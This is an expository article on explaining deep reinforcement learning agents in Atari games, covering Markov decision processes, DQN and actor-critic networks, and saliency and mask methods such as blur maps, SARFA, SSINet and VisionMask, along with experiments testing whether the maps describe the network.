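# Explaining a Reinforcement Learning Agent: Its Network or Its Reward

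## Policies, rewards and feature attribution

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It takes actions in an environment and receives numerical rewards from it, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more of them. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, and nobody can tell from its weights why it chose one action rather than another. Explaining such agents has become its own research field. Much of this work uses games for the Atari 2600, a late-1970s console, because people can follow what happens on the screen and the games are still hard enough to need a network.

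In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. When a trained agent moves its paddle left, there are two ways to explain the move. One is by what the network responded to. The ball was low on the left and falling, and its pixels raised the output for "left". Without them, the network would have chosen another action. The other is by the reward the move leads to. It puts the paddle under the ball, which bounces back up and breaks a brick, and the brick scores. The two explanations often pick out the same pixels, but they can differ, and researchers disagree about which of them explains the agent.

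### The decision process

Reinforcement learning is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) defines this as a tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, p, r, \gamma)$: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how states change, a reward function and a discount factor. At step $t$ the environment is in state $S_t = s$ and the agent takes action $A_t = a$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ and returns a reward $R_{t+1}$, whose expected value is $r(s, a, s')$. In Breakout, the state consists of the ball's position and velocity, the paddle's position and the remaining bricks. The actions are joystick commands, and the reward is the change in score.

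"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, treats this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. A single Breakout frame does not meet this requirement because it shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving.

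A **policy** gives the probability of each action in each state:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \Pr(A_t = a \mid S_t = s).$$

When the ball is falling to the left of the paddle, a good policy puts nearly all of its probability on "left".

The **reward** is the number that follows one action. The **return** adds up the rewards from a moment onwards and shrinks the later ones by the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1:

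$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}.$$

The move to the left earns no reward at the step where it happens. Suppose the brick breaks 30 steps later and is worth one point. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the setting used in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017), the brick adds $0.99^{30} \approx 0.74$ to the return. Breakout also has no reward penalty for a missed ball. The agent loses a life, which lowers the return only through the bricks it never gets to break.

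A **value function** is the expected return, from a state or from an action in a state, for an agent that follows a given policy:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s] = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, q_\pi(s, a).$$

The action value $q_\pi(s, a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, regardless of what the policy would have chosen, and then follows the policy. The value of a state is the average of its action values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action.

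A state can have a high value before the agent receives any reward. In Pong, a table tennis video game, the agent of Greydanus and colleagues beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. While such a shot is in flight, the reward is still zero, but the value already includes the nearly certain point. A state's value can also be lower than its immediate reward. In a small grid world in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, any move from one special square gives a reward of 10. Under a policy of random moves, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the square's value is only 8.8, because the move lands the agent near an edge, where it is likely to bump into the wall and lose points. A better policy would give the same square a higher value, because value depends on both the state and the policy.

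### What goes into the network and what comes out

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), the agent that later work used as a template. The console draws frames of 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours. Preprocessing converts each frame to greyscale, shrinks it and crops it to a square of 84 by 84 pixels that roughly covers the playing area. The network's input is the last four of these frames, or 28,224 numbers, so it can detect the direction and speed of the ball. The network has no access to the memory of the emulator, the program that imitates the console.

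The stack then passes through two convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the image, and a layer of 256 units. The output layer has one number for each valid action, and a game has between 4 and 18 valid actions. Each number is an estimate of the return if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest number, except for a share of moves that it makes at random to explore.

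The other common design is the actor-critic. The version in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) has two kinds of output on top of shared layers. The actor outputs the policy, a list of action probabilities that sum to 1. The critic outputs a single number that estimates the value of the state. After training, the agent uses only the action probabilities to choose a move. Greydanus and colleagues studied a variant that takes one 80 by 80 frame at a time and carries information forward in a recurrent memory instead of using a stack of frames.

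In either design, the weights are specific to one game. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the Atari experiments used the same architecture and training procedure for each game, but that a network trained on one game could not play another well.

### Where the reward enters, and where it does not

The reward shapes the weights during training. A DQN learns by shrinking the squared gap between its estimate for the action taken and a target that contains the reward just received:

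$$\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta_{\text{old}}) - Q(s, a; \theta)\right)^2.$$

Here $\theta$ is the current weights and $\theta_{\text{old}}$ is an earlier copy. If a brick has just broken, $r$ is 1, which raises the target, and the weights shift to raise the estimate for that action in that situation. Over many updates, the second term raises the estimates for earlier steps too.

An actor-critic changes its weights in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t; \theta)\, \hat{A}_t$, with

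$$\hat{A}_t = \left[\, r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) \,\right] - V(s_t).$$

The 2016 paper writes $r_t$ for the reward that the textbook chapter calls $R_{t+1}$. The bracket adds the discounted rewards of the next $k$ steps to the critic's estimate of the rewards after them. The term outside the bracket is the critic's estimate at the start. When the bracketed sum exceeds that estimate, $\hat{A}_t$ is positive and the action becomes more probable.

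Neither formula is used after training. The finished network is a fixed function from pixels to a few numbers, and in both standard designs the reward is not one of its inputs, though some other designs do feed the last reward back in. Any trace of the reward in the input would have to be visual, such as score digits still visible after cropping. If someone rewrote the emulator so that every broken brick subtracted a point, the frozen network would send the same joystick commands when given the same frames.

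The environment turns a command into a reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* always treats the reward as computed outside the agent, even when the computation happens inside a robot's own body, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. The boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of what the agent controls, so an agent may still know a great deal about how its reward is computed.

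The boundary between agent and environment is less firm on the input side. A preprocessing step can count as part of either, and Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that value functions depend on the choice. The choice also determines whether an explanation treats the coloured pixels on the console's screen or the grey pixels in the cropped stack as the input, but the reward is outside the network in both cases.

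The network turns a frame into a command, and the emulator turns that command into a reward. The first answer about Breakout stops at the command, so it needs only the network, while the second continues to the reward and needs the emulator as well. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, hold that an explanation that stops at the command explains a neural network but not yet a reinforcement learning agent. They also note that a network is differentiable, so one can calculate how a tiny change in a pixel would change an output. The emulator provides no such derivative, so the calculation cannot continue from the command to the reward.

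The reward used to train an agent can differ from the score used to test it. Mnih and colleagues trained their 2013 network with every positive reward set to 1 and every negative one to −1, then tested it on the real scores. In Breakout, bricks in the higher rows are worth more points, but the network received a reward of 1 for any brick. Explaining its behavior in terms of the score would therefore rely on differences in point value that never affected its weights.

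### Attributing a quantity to pixels

A **feature attribution** assigns each input feature $x_1, \dots, x_n$ a number for how much it mattered to some quantity $f$. Features can be readings such as the speed of a car. In Atari work they are usually pixels, and the attribution is then a **saliency map**, a heat map drawn over the frame. The simplest method uses the derivative $\partial f / \partial x_i$ as the score of pixel $i$. Other methods alter a patch of the frame, for instance by blurring it, and measure how much $f$ changes.

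A **mask** is an array of weights between 0 and 1 that multiplies the input, so that only part of the frame gets through:

$$\tilde{s}_t = m_t \odot s_t.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The masks of Yang and colleagues apply one weight to all input channels at a given position. When the channels are four stacked frames, such a mask cannot keep a patch in the newest frame and remove it from the three older ones. A weight of zero also turns the patch black, which is the background colour of Breakout, so when the ball is masked, the input shows no ball rather than a ball at an unknown position.

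All of this can be done after training without changing the network's weights, and researchers call such explanations post hoc. The alternative is to build attention into the agent by including a module that learns, as the agent learns to play, how much weight to give each region of the frame. These attention weights help determine the agent's action, whereas a heat map computed afterwards does not. But this approach usually requires retraining the agent, so, as Yang and colleagues observe, it is unsuitable for an agent that already exists or whose structure can't be changed.

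Feature attribution requires choosing $f$ first, and the choice affects the result. Greydanus and colleagues drew two saliency maps for each frame, one for the policy and one for the value estimate, both from the same network. They found that the regions that mattered most to the policy were generally very different from those that mattered to the value estimate. Strong Breakout agents dig a tunnel through the side of the wall so that the ball bounces above the bricks and scores quickly. In one game, the value map was nearly blank, but 20 frames later it lit up at the far left of the wall and stayed lit there for the next 70 frames. The policy map came to settle on the ball and the paddle as training went on, so it would attribute a move to the left to the ball, while the value map would attribute it to the bricks.

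Even a single output of a DQN raises two questions, why the estimate has its value and why the agent chooses its move. The output for "left" estimates the return from moving left, but the agent chooses that move only if the estimate exceeds those for the other actions. If an extra row of bricks raised all the outputs equally, it would change the estimate but not the move.

Beechey and colleagues divide what can be explained about an agent into behaviour, outcomes and predictions. They criticise earlier work with Shapley values (a rule from game theory for dividing credit) for often leaving unclear which of these it was explaining. Their example is a self-driving car that follows road signs to its destination. At the first junction the sign points right and the car turns right, although the route to the left is the same length. The arrow on the sign therefore explains the car's behaviour but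 not the outcome, which is the distance travelled. The number of miles on the sign doesn't affect how the car drives, but an observer can use it to predict how far the car still has to go.

For the Breakout agent the candidates are these:

| Quantity | What produces it | What "why left?" then asks |
|---|---|---|
| Action (behaviour) | The network | Which pixels made "left" more probable than the other moves? |
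| Value estimate (prediction) | The network, or an outside observer | Which pixels raised or lowered the estimated return? |
| Reward (outcome) | The environment, after one step | Which pixels did the network need for this step to earn what it earned? |
| Return (outcome) | The environment, together with all later actions | Which pixels did the network need for the rest of the game to go as well as it did? |

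In Breakout, attributing the immediate reward to pixels often yields nothing, because on most steps the reward is zero whether the paddle moves left or right. The return does depend on the move, but it also depends on every later action, so anyone who hides a patch of the screen to measure its effect must decide whether to hide it for one step or until the game ends.

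## Explanations that hold the agent's action fixed

**Action matching** judges a set of input features by whether the network acts the same way when it receives only those features. For the Breakout agent, one could keep the pixels of the ball and the paddle, turn the rest of the frame black, and run the network again. If it still outputs "left", those pixels were enough for the move. For a policy $\pi$, a state $s$ and a mask $m$, the condition is

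$$\pi(m \odot s) \approx \pi(s).$$

How strict this requirement is depends on whether the mask must preserve only the most probable action or the probabilities of all the actions. Suppose the network gives "left" a probability of 0.40, "stay" 0.35 and "right" 0.25 on the full frame, but gives "left" 0.90 on the masked frame. The mask passes if only the most probable action has to match, since that is still "left". It fails if the probabilities have to match, because hiding the pixels reduced the combined probability of the other two actions from 0.60 to 0.10. Exactly equal probabilities are hard to achieve, and Yang and colleagues, who compare action matching with reward matching, do not aim for them.

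A mask that keeps the whole frame always passes. The condition explains something only together with a demand that the mask be small.

Many methods instead alter one part of the frame and measure how much the output changes. The two tests can disagree when a frame contains the same information twice. Suppose a marker at the top of the screen always shows the best move, and the network can play from either the marker or the ball. Hiding either one alone leaves the action unchanged, so both score zero on the altering test. A small mask has to keep one of them, but the choice is arbitrary.

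### Small changes and blurred patches

Gradient saliency is the oldest of these methods and the cheapest. It picks one output $f$, such as the chosen action's score before the network turns scores into probabilities, and gives each pixel the size of the derivative:

$$S_i = \left| \frac{\partial f(s)}{\partial s_i} \right|.$$

The matrix of all these derivatives is the Jacobian, so the method is also called Jacobian saliency. One backward pass through the network computes every pixel's score.

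Taking the derivative of the network's output with respect to each pixel of an Atari frame usually produces a scatter of bright points that is hard to match to objects. Greydanus and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a derivative describes tiny pixel changes, and the combination of these that most affects the output need not look like anything the game can draw. In Breakout, for example, the ball moves as a block of pixels, and no single pixel ever brightens slightly on its own.

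Some variants average the derivative over many inputs. Integrated gradients, for example, averages it along a straight line from a baseline input $b$ to the actual state and multiplies the average by $s_i - b_i$. Averaging does not remove the difficulty. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested integrated gradients on a version of Pac-Man whose input is a set of grids with a 1 wherever there is food, a wall or a ghost. The points along the line contain fractions of a ghost, which the game never produces.

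Another variant, Grad-CAM, works on the feature maps $L^k$ of the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata, in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, applied it to actor-critic agents. For an action $a$ with score $h^a$, each feature map receives a weight equal to its average derivative, and the heat map is the weighted sum:

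$$\alpha_k^a = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial h^a}{\partial L^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^a = \mathrm{ELU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^a L^k\Big).$$

Here $Z$ is the number of positions in a feature map, and ELU is a function that leaves positive values unchanged and compresses negative ones. The last layer is much smaller than the frame, so the enlarged map shows coarse patches. The method gives a separate map for each action, including actions the agent did not take. In BeamRider, a space shooter, the map highlighted the agent's three unused torpedoes, even on frames where the chosen action would not fire one. In Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface for air, the map barely highlighted the oxygen bar, and the agent had never learned to surface.

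The blur method of Greydanus and colleagues makes a larger change, and one with a visual meaning. It replaces a small region of the newest frame $I_t$ with a blurred copy of itself:

$$\Phi(I_t, i, j) = I_t \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j).$$

$A(I_t)$ is the whole frame after a Gaussian blur, and $M(i,j)$ is a soft round spot centred on pixel $(i,j)$. Inside the spot the blurred frame shows through, and outside it the frame stays sharp. A grey square would bring in new edges that the network might react to, whereas the blur smears the ball and makes its position less certain. The score of the spot is

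$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \right\rVert^2,$$

where $\pi_u$ is the list of action scores before they become probabilities (the logits), and $I'_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames with only the newest one blurred. The value map uses the same formula with the critic's estimate $V$ in place of $\pi_u$. Only the policy map concerns the action. Greydanus and colleagues blurred at every fifth pixel in each direction, which comes to 256 blurred copies of an 80 by 80 frame, and drew the result as soft blobs, blue for the policy and red for the value.

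The blur affects only the newest frame, so the agent's recurrent memory still holds whatever it took from earlier frames. A dark patch over the ball therefore means that the newest view of the ball added little, but the network may still be using what it remembers of the ball. The score is also computed from logits, so it can be positive even when the action probabilities don't change. If a blur raises all four logits of a four-action game by 1, the probabilities stay the same, but the score is $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 4 \cdot 1^2 = 2$. Greydanus and colleagues chose logits because the maps came out sharper.

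### What the blur maps were evidence for

Greydanus and colleagues revised their explanation of their Pong agent's strategy after seeing the maps. They had watched it play and supposed that it lured the opponent towards the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. But as the agent lined up its winning shot, the policy map highlighted its own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the approaching ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that exploited the deterministic movement of the ball and opponent, and that it had overfitted to this one opponent.

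The map alone does not establish this, because an agent that followed the ball through its memory could produce the same map. In a further experiment, they shrank the memory vector by 1% and found that this changed the policy of the Pong and Breakout agents most just before the ball reached the paddle. They call the result preliminary, because the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. The way an agent plays is better evidence for a fixed routine. The fully trained Pong agent of Weitkamp and colleagues won all 100 of its test games 21 to 0 and, after the opening, repeated the same shot in every round. A less trained agent averaged a score of 14.99, and its maps followed the ball.

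Greydanus and colleagues asked whether a Space Invaders agent aimed at single aliens or fired into the crowd. The policy map highlighted one alien before the shot, and the value map highlighted the same alien while the shot was on its way, so they concluded that the agent aimed. The maps of half-trained agents instead highlighted the shields above the ship, and these agents seemed to fire upwards without aiming.

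They also used the maps to find out why some agents played badly. Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents seemed to track the corridors they had cleared of dots, but their maps did not highlight the ghosts. The researchers then looked at the reward function and noticed that being caught by a ghost earns a reward of zero, which is probably why the networks ignored the ghosts.

None of these readings can be checked against an independent answer, but Greydanus and colleagues designed an experiment that supplied such an answer. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, one per action, and lit the pixel for the action that a strong agent, the expert, was most likely to take. They then trained new networks to copy the expert's choices. Control networks received the same training but with random values in the hint pixels, so they had to use the game itself. After three million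 frames, both kinds of network scored at or above human level in Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly separated the two groups in all three games, because the maps for the hint-trained networks lit up at the hint pixels.

This is good evidence that the method can find a shortcut when a network depends on one heavily. It is weaker evidence for the subtler explanations of Pong and Space Invaders, which concern the network's strategy as well as the pixels it uses. The hint-trained networks had also learned by imitation, without any reward, so the experiment tests only how well the map describes a network.

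### Effects on the chosen action alone

A blur score adds up changes over all the actions, so a feature can score highly without having much to do with the action the agent chose. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) illustrates this with a chess position in which the engine Stockfish moves a bishop to b6 and traps two black pieces. Removing White's queen lowers the value of every move, so earlier methods marked the queen as important, although it has no part in the trap. They also marked a black pawn whose removal makes a different bishop move, to b4, more attractive.

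Their method, SARFA, starts from the action values $Q(s,a)$ and compares the state $s$ with an altered state $s'$. A softmax turns the values into shares that sum to 1, and the share of the chosen action $\hat{a}$ is

$$P(s,\hat{a}) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat{a})}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)}}, \quad \text{where } b \text{ runs over all actions.}$$

*Specificity* is the drop in this share, $\Delta p = P(s,\hat{a}) - P(s',\hat{a})$. *Relevance* asks whether the alteration reshuffled the other actions. The method computes the shares again with $\hat{a}$ left out, measures how far they moved with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ (zero when two distributions are identical), and sets $K = 1/(1 + D_{KL})$. The saliency of the feature is the harmonic mean of the two numbers:

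$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}.$$

Suppose a Breakout agent values "left" at 2, "stay" at 1 and "right" at 0, so that "left" has a share of 0.67. Hiding three different features gives these invented values:

| Hidden feature | New values (left, stay, right) | Drop in the value of "left" | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extra row of bricks | 1, 0, −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
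| The ball | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Something that makes "right" a bad move | 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The extra bricks raise every action's value equally, so they don't affect which move the agent chooses. A method that tracks the value of "left", or of the state, still registers a change of 1, whereas SARFA gives the bricks a score of zero.

The last row is more debatable. Hiding the feature makes "right" the best action, so the network's choice of "left" depended on that feature. SARFA still lowers the feature's score, from 0.59 to 0.48, because the change came through another action. Puri and colleagues intend this, because they consider the pawn irrelevant to the bishop's move to b6. But someone asking why the engine chose b6 over b4 would probably want to know about the pawn.

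The softmax also makes the score depend on the units of the reward. If every value in the example were ten times smaller, the agent would make the same choices, but the ball's score would fall from 0.62 to 0.09.

On Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, SARFA's maps are tighter than blur maps and leave out regions that seem irrelevant to the move, but this comparison uses only a few example frames. The numerical comparisons are all on chess, where maps were judged against the pieces that strong human players considered important. A network may depend on different pieces than people do.

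### Masks learned from the agent's own play

These maps score one patch at a time, so the high-scoring patches together may not produce the same move, as the condition $\pi(m \odot s) \approx \pi(s)$ requires. The alternative is to train a second network to output the mask, using this condition as the training objective.

SSINet, from Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, does this. The trained agent first plays and records 50,000 states with its actions. The researchers then freeze the agent and train the mask network $f_\theta$ on those states with the loss

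$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tfrac{1}{2} \left\lVert \pi(f_\theta(s_i) \odot s_i) - \pi(s_i) \right\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \left\lVert f_\theta(s_i) \right\rVert_1 .$$

The matching term compares the agent's full output on the masked frame with its output on the original. In Atari games that output is the list of action probabilities, and in Duckietown, a driving simulator, it is a speed and a steering angle. The sparsity term adds up all the mask weights. Lowering a weight slightly reduces the sparsity penalty by $\alpha$ times the change, so a pixel stays bright only if dimming it would increase the mismatch by more than that. The mask network reuses the agent's convolutional layers and trains only the layers that turn their output into a full-size mask.

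The masks are sharper than blur maps and follow the outlines of objects. In a tennis game they keep the players, the ball and the net, and in Duckietown they keep the white edge line and the dashed yellow centre line. When Shi and colleagues raised $\alpha$, the distant parts of the lines disappeared first, then the outer edges of the near parts. The order of disappearance ranks the regions by importance, so readers don't have to compare shades in a heat map.

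Multiplying the image by a mask works poorly for dark objects, because a black object looks the same whether the mask keeps it or hides it. One of the relevant features in the tennis game is black, so Shi and colleagues had to add a small constant to every pixel before the method worked there.

They also used the masks to diagnose failures. An agent trained on a plain road got stuck at a corner between grass and a lake, and over the preceding frames the mask had shifted from the edge line to the scenery. They call this change "attention shift" and blame it for the failure. But if the mask network was also trained only on the plain road, the shift could be partly the mask network's own error on unfamiliar frames.

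VisionMask, from Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, produces a separate mask for every action the agent could take. It fills the hidden part of the frame with a reference image $r$ instead of black:

$$s_i = s \odot m_i + r \odot (1 - m_i).$$

The best choice for $r$ in their tests was the game's background colour. Let $z_{ij}$ be the agent's logit for action $j$ when it receives the frame under the mask for action $i$, and let $a$ be the action it chose on the full frame. Apart from a constant factor, the main part of the loss is

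$$-\log\frac{\exp z_{aa}}{\sum_i \exp z_{ai}} \; - \; \log\frac{\exp z_{aa}}{\sum_i \exp z_{ia}}.$$

The left-hand term is small when the frame under the mask for "left" makes the network rank "left" above the other moves. The right-hand term is small when the logit for "left" is higher under that mask than under the masks for the other actions. A third term pushes the network towards equal action probabilities when it sees only the pixels the mask leaves out. This helps the mask capture duplicated information. If the ball and the marker each suffice for "left", a mask that keeps only the ball leaves the marker visible in the remaining pixels, so the network still chooses "left" there and the loss stays high until the mask includes both. The last term pulls the average mask weight towards a set share of the frame, such as a tenth.

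VisionMask matches the agent's action but not its action probabilities. Its loss keeps falling as the probability of the chosen action rises towards 1, so an action that was only slightly more probable than the others on the full frame can have a probability near 1 on the masked frame, a change that SSINet's loss would penalise.

Zuo and colleagues measured how often the agent chose the same action when it saw the masked frame instead of the full one, using frames held back from training. With VisionMask, it did so on 95.9% of frames in Super Mario Bros., 98.7% in Enduro, 99.6% in Seaquest and 87.8% in VizDoom, a three-dimensional shooter. With blur maps as masks, the rate in Mario was only 16.9%, hardly more than choosing at random among the game's seven commands would give. But in a highway driving simulator, blur maps reached 92.7% and SARFA 97.6%, against 98.1% for VisionMask, so the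 advantage of training on the condition depends a good deal on the environment.

The masks pick out single objects on the screen. In one Mario frame, the character steps left and the mask covers a piranha plant. When the researchers removed the plant, the network's action changed to jumping right. In Seaquest, erasing half of the oxygen bar changed the action from diving to staying at the surface. These edits are more informative than the heat maps they started from because they show which action the network takes when the object is changed.

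### Attention built into the agent

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, put the mask inside the network. Their agent divides the processed frame into a grid of 27 by 20 positions. At each step its memory produces four query vectors, and each query $q$ is compared with a key vector $K_{ij}$ at every position:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q \cdot K_{ij})}{\sum_{i',j'} \exp(q \cdot K_{i'j'})}, \qquad \text{answer} = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij} V_{ij}.$$

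The weights $A_{ij}$ sum to 1, and $V_{ij}$ holds the content of each position. The agent gets information about the current frame only through the four answers, so a position with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. In Breakout, the weights first spread around the ball and then contract to a spot on its path, and the paddle moves when the ball crosses that spot. Mott and colleagues call such spots trip wires. They also pasted an extra fish into the Seaquest image, at a place and time where none ever appears. The weights moved to the fish, and the agent turned and fired at it.

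*Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2021) used a simpler design, with one attention mask for the policy branch and another for the value branch. In Seaquest, the policy mask highlighted the oxygen gauge when the air was low, but not after the submarine had refilled.

Adding attention also produced a different agent. Mott and colleagues' agent had a median score of 407% of the human level over 57 games, compared with 285% for an ordinary feedforward network. In their blur maps of both agents in Ms. Pac-Man, the ordinary agent's value estimate depended mostly on the score display, while the attention agent's depended on the paths ahead. The attention maps therefore would not have explained why the ordinary agent acted as it did. The grid positions also don't correspond to individual pixels, because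 the layers before the attention step have already mixed in neighbouring pixels and earlier frames.

### From a heat map to a forecast

A bright pellet on a Pac-Man heat map shows that the pellet mattered, but not whether the agent is about to eat it. People guess the action from what they know about the game, and their guesses may differ. Chen and colleagues replace these guesses with a fixed rule that predicts an action from the attributions.

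The rule assigns each feature $i$ the action towards which it contributes most, $G_i = \arg\max_a g_i(s, a)$, where $g_i(s,a)$ is the feature's attribution for action $a$. In their main version this is occlusion: set the feature to a baseline value and record how far the action's softmax share drops. The features then vote, but only those within a distance $\lambda$ of the agent:

$$\hat{f}_\lambda(s) = \arg\max_a \left|\{\, i : r_i(s) \le \lambda,\; G_i = a \,\}\right|.$$

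If five nearby pellets point west and three point north, the prediction is "west". The *agreement* score is the share of states in which the prediction matches the network's actual choice. In Pac-Man, $r_i$ is the number of steps to the feature, and in Breakout it depends on how many bricks are between the agent and a given brick. Chen and colleagues introduced the limit because their heat maps gave high scores to food on the far side of the maze, even though altering everything at that distance rarely changed the action.

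Occlusion reconstructed the actions best in most games. Gradient methods sometimes assigned a pellet to a direction in which Pac-Man could not have reached it. Applying the rule to agents at different stages of training also gave a rough history of what they had learned. An agent that still lost every game already agreed with the ghost features about as well as a good agent did, and agreement with the food features came later. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the agent learned to survive before it learned to win.

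Predicting the agent's moves is a stricter test than producing a picture, because a prediction can be wrong. But the researchers supply the distance measure and the voting method, and both contain knowledge of the game. "Go where most of the nearby food is" would predict many of a good Pac-Man player's moves regardless of what its network computed. High agreement therefore shows that their method predicts the agent's moves, but not how much of that success comes from the attributions.

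### What a perfect match would predict

Suppose a mask meets the condition exactly, so that $\pi(m \odot s) = \pi(s)$ with every probability equal. A reader can then predict the network's output on only one additional input, the frame with the hidden pixels turned black. The result doesn't establish what the network would output if the bricks in the hidden region were arranged differently, because the test didn't include such a frame.

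Most readers take a heat map to promise more than that, namely that the hidden pixels do not matter. The condition for this is

$$\pi(s') = \pi(s) \quad \text{for every state } s' \text{ with } m \odot s' = m \odot s.$$

Suppose a mask keeps the ball and the paddle, and the agent's action probabilities stay the same however the hidden region is filled. The reader can then predict those probabilities for any frame stack with the same ball and paddle pixels, however many bricks remain. If the agent has a memory, its contents must also be the same. None of the methods checks this condition, since each tries only one or a few ways of filling the hidden region.

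Even so, the prediction applies only to that one position of the ball and paddle. If the ball were three pixels further right, the reader would need a new mask and would have to guess at the rule that connects the two masks. If the match were exact on every frame the agent could meet, the reader could play whole games from masked frames and get the same joystick commands with the same probabilities. The reader would still have to run the emulator to learn what those commands earn.

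## Tests of whether saliency maps describe the network

If a saliency map accurately describes a network, changing the pixels it marks should change the network's output, and changing the network's weights should change the map. Researchers have tested both predictions. They have also checked claims that people base on the maps, such as "the agent aims for the tunnel". These claims often go well beyond what a map measures.

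### Claims that people read off maps

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) begins with a survey of 90 papers, 11 of which used saliency maps to explain an agent's behaviour. Those 11 papers made 46 claims based on the maps. All 46 interpreted a bright region as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed what the network had learned. Only three claims had further experimental evidence, and for one of those the evidence was more saliency maps from extra runs.

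Some of the claims were impossible to test. One paper claimed that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could show that it hadn't. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend stating claims in a fixed form: if certain objects are salient, the agent has learned a certain representation, which produces a certain behaviour. For Breakout, this becomes "if the bricks are salient, the agent has learned to recognise a half-finished tunnel, and so it moves the paddle to send the ball there". An experimenter can then move the bricks and see what happens.

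Blurring a patch produces a picture that the game never draws. To avoid this, Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets users edit the game's state and then draws the frame as usual. They trained actor-critic agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. For each edited state, they computed gradient maps, blur maps and object maps, which are made by painting over one whole object at a time.

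One test used a Breakout frame in which the saliency map was bright around the tunnel through the wall. The tunnel became less salient when the wall was moved left and more salient when it was moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left along with the wall did not restore the original pattern. The brightness depended on where the tunnel was on the screen, so it was poor evidence that the agent aimed at tunnels in general.

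In saliency maps for Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character. The game is deterministic, so the agent might have been using the score to tell how far along a memorised route it was. In separate tests, the researchers froze the displayed score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps, and replaced it with random numbers. These edits reduced the reward by different amounts, mostly because the agent died early. Yet the score's brightness on the map changed over time almost as it did in normal play. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

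The last claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach the player. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 for the five enemies. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions directly, the correlation stayed between −0.06 and 0.04. They concluded that saliency maps can suggest a hypothesis but cannot confirm it.

The experiments support that conclusion about the claims, but they are weaker evidence against the maps. Atrey and colleagues assume that an agent that has learned about tunnels will respond to them in the same way anywhere on the screen. But a network may have learned to respond to tunnels on one side only, in which case a dim map over a relocated tunnel is correct. Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, raise a related objection. When a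 hypothesis fails, either the map was wrong or the person misread it, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two. The Amidar maps were partly right, since they marked the score as important and altering the score did change the agent's performance, but they did not indicate which scores would reduce it.

A later intervention on Breakout supported the saliency maps. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents with each of four algorithms, all on the same network architecture. The algorithms were two actor-critics (A2C and PPO), DQN, and QR-DQN, a DQN variant that predicts a whole distribution of returns. The researchers summed the saliency over each object and averaged it over 50 frames. Late in training, the bricks received about 60% of the total saliency in the DQN and QR-DQN agents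 and about 20% in the actor-critics.

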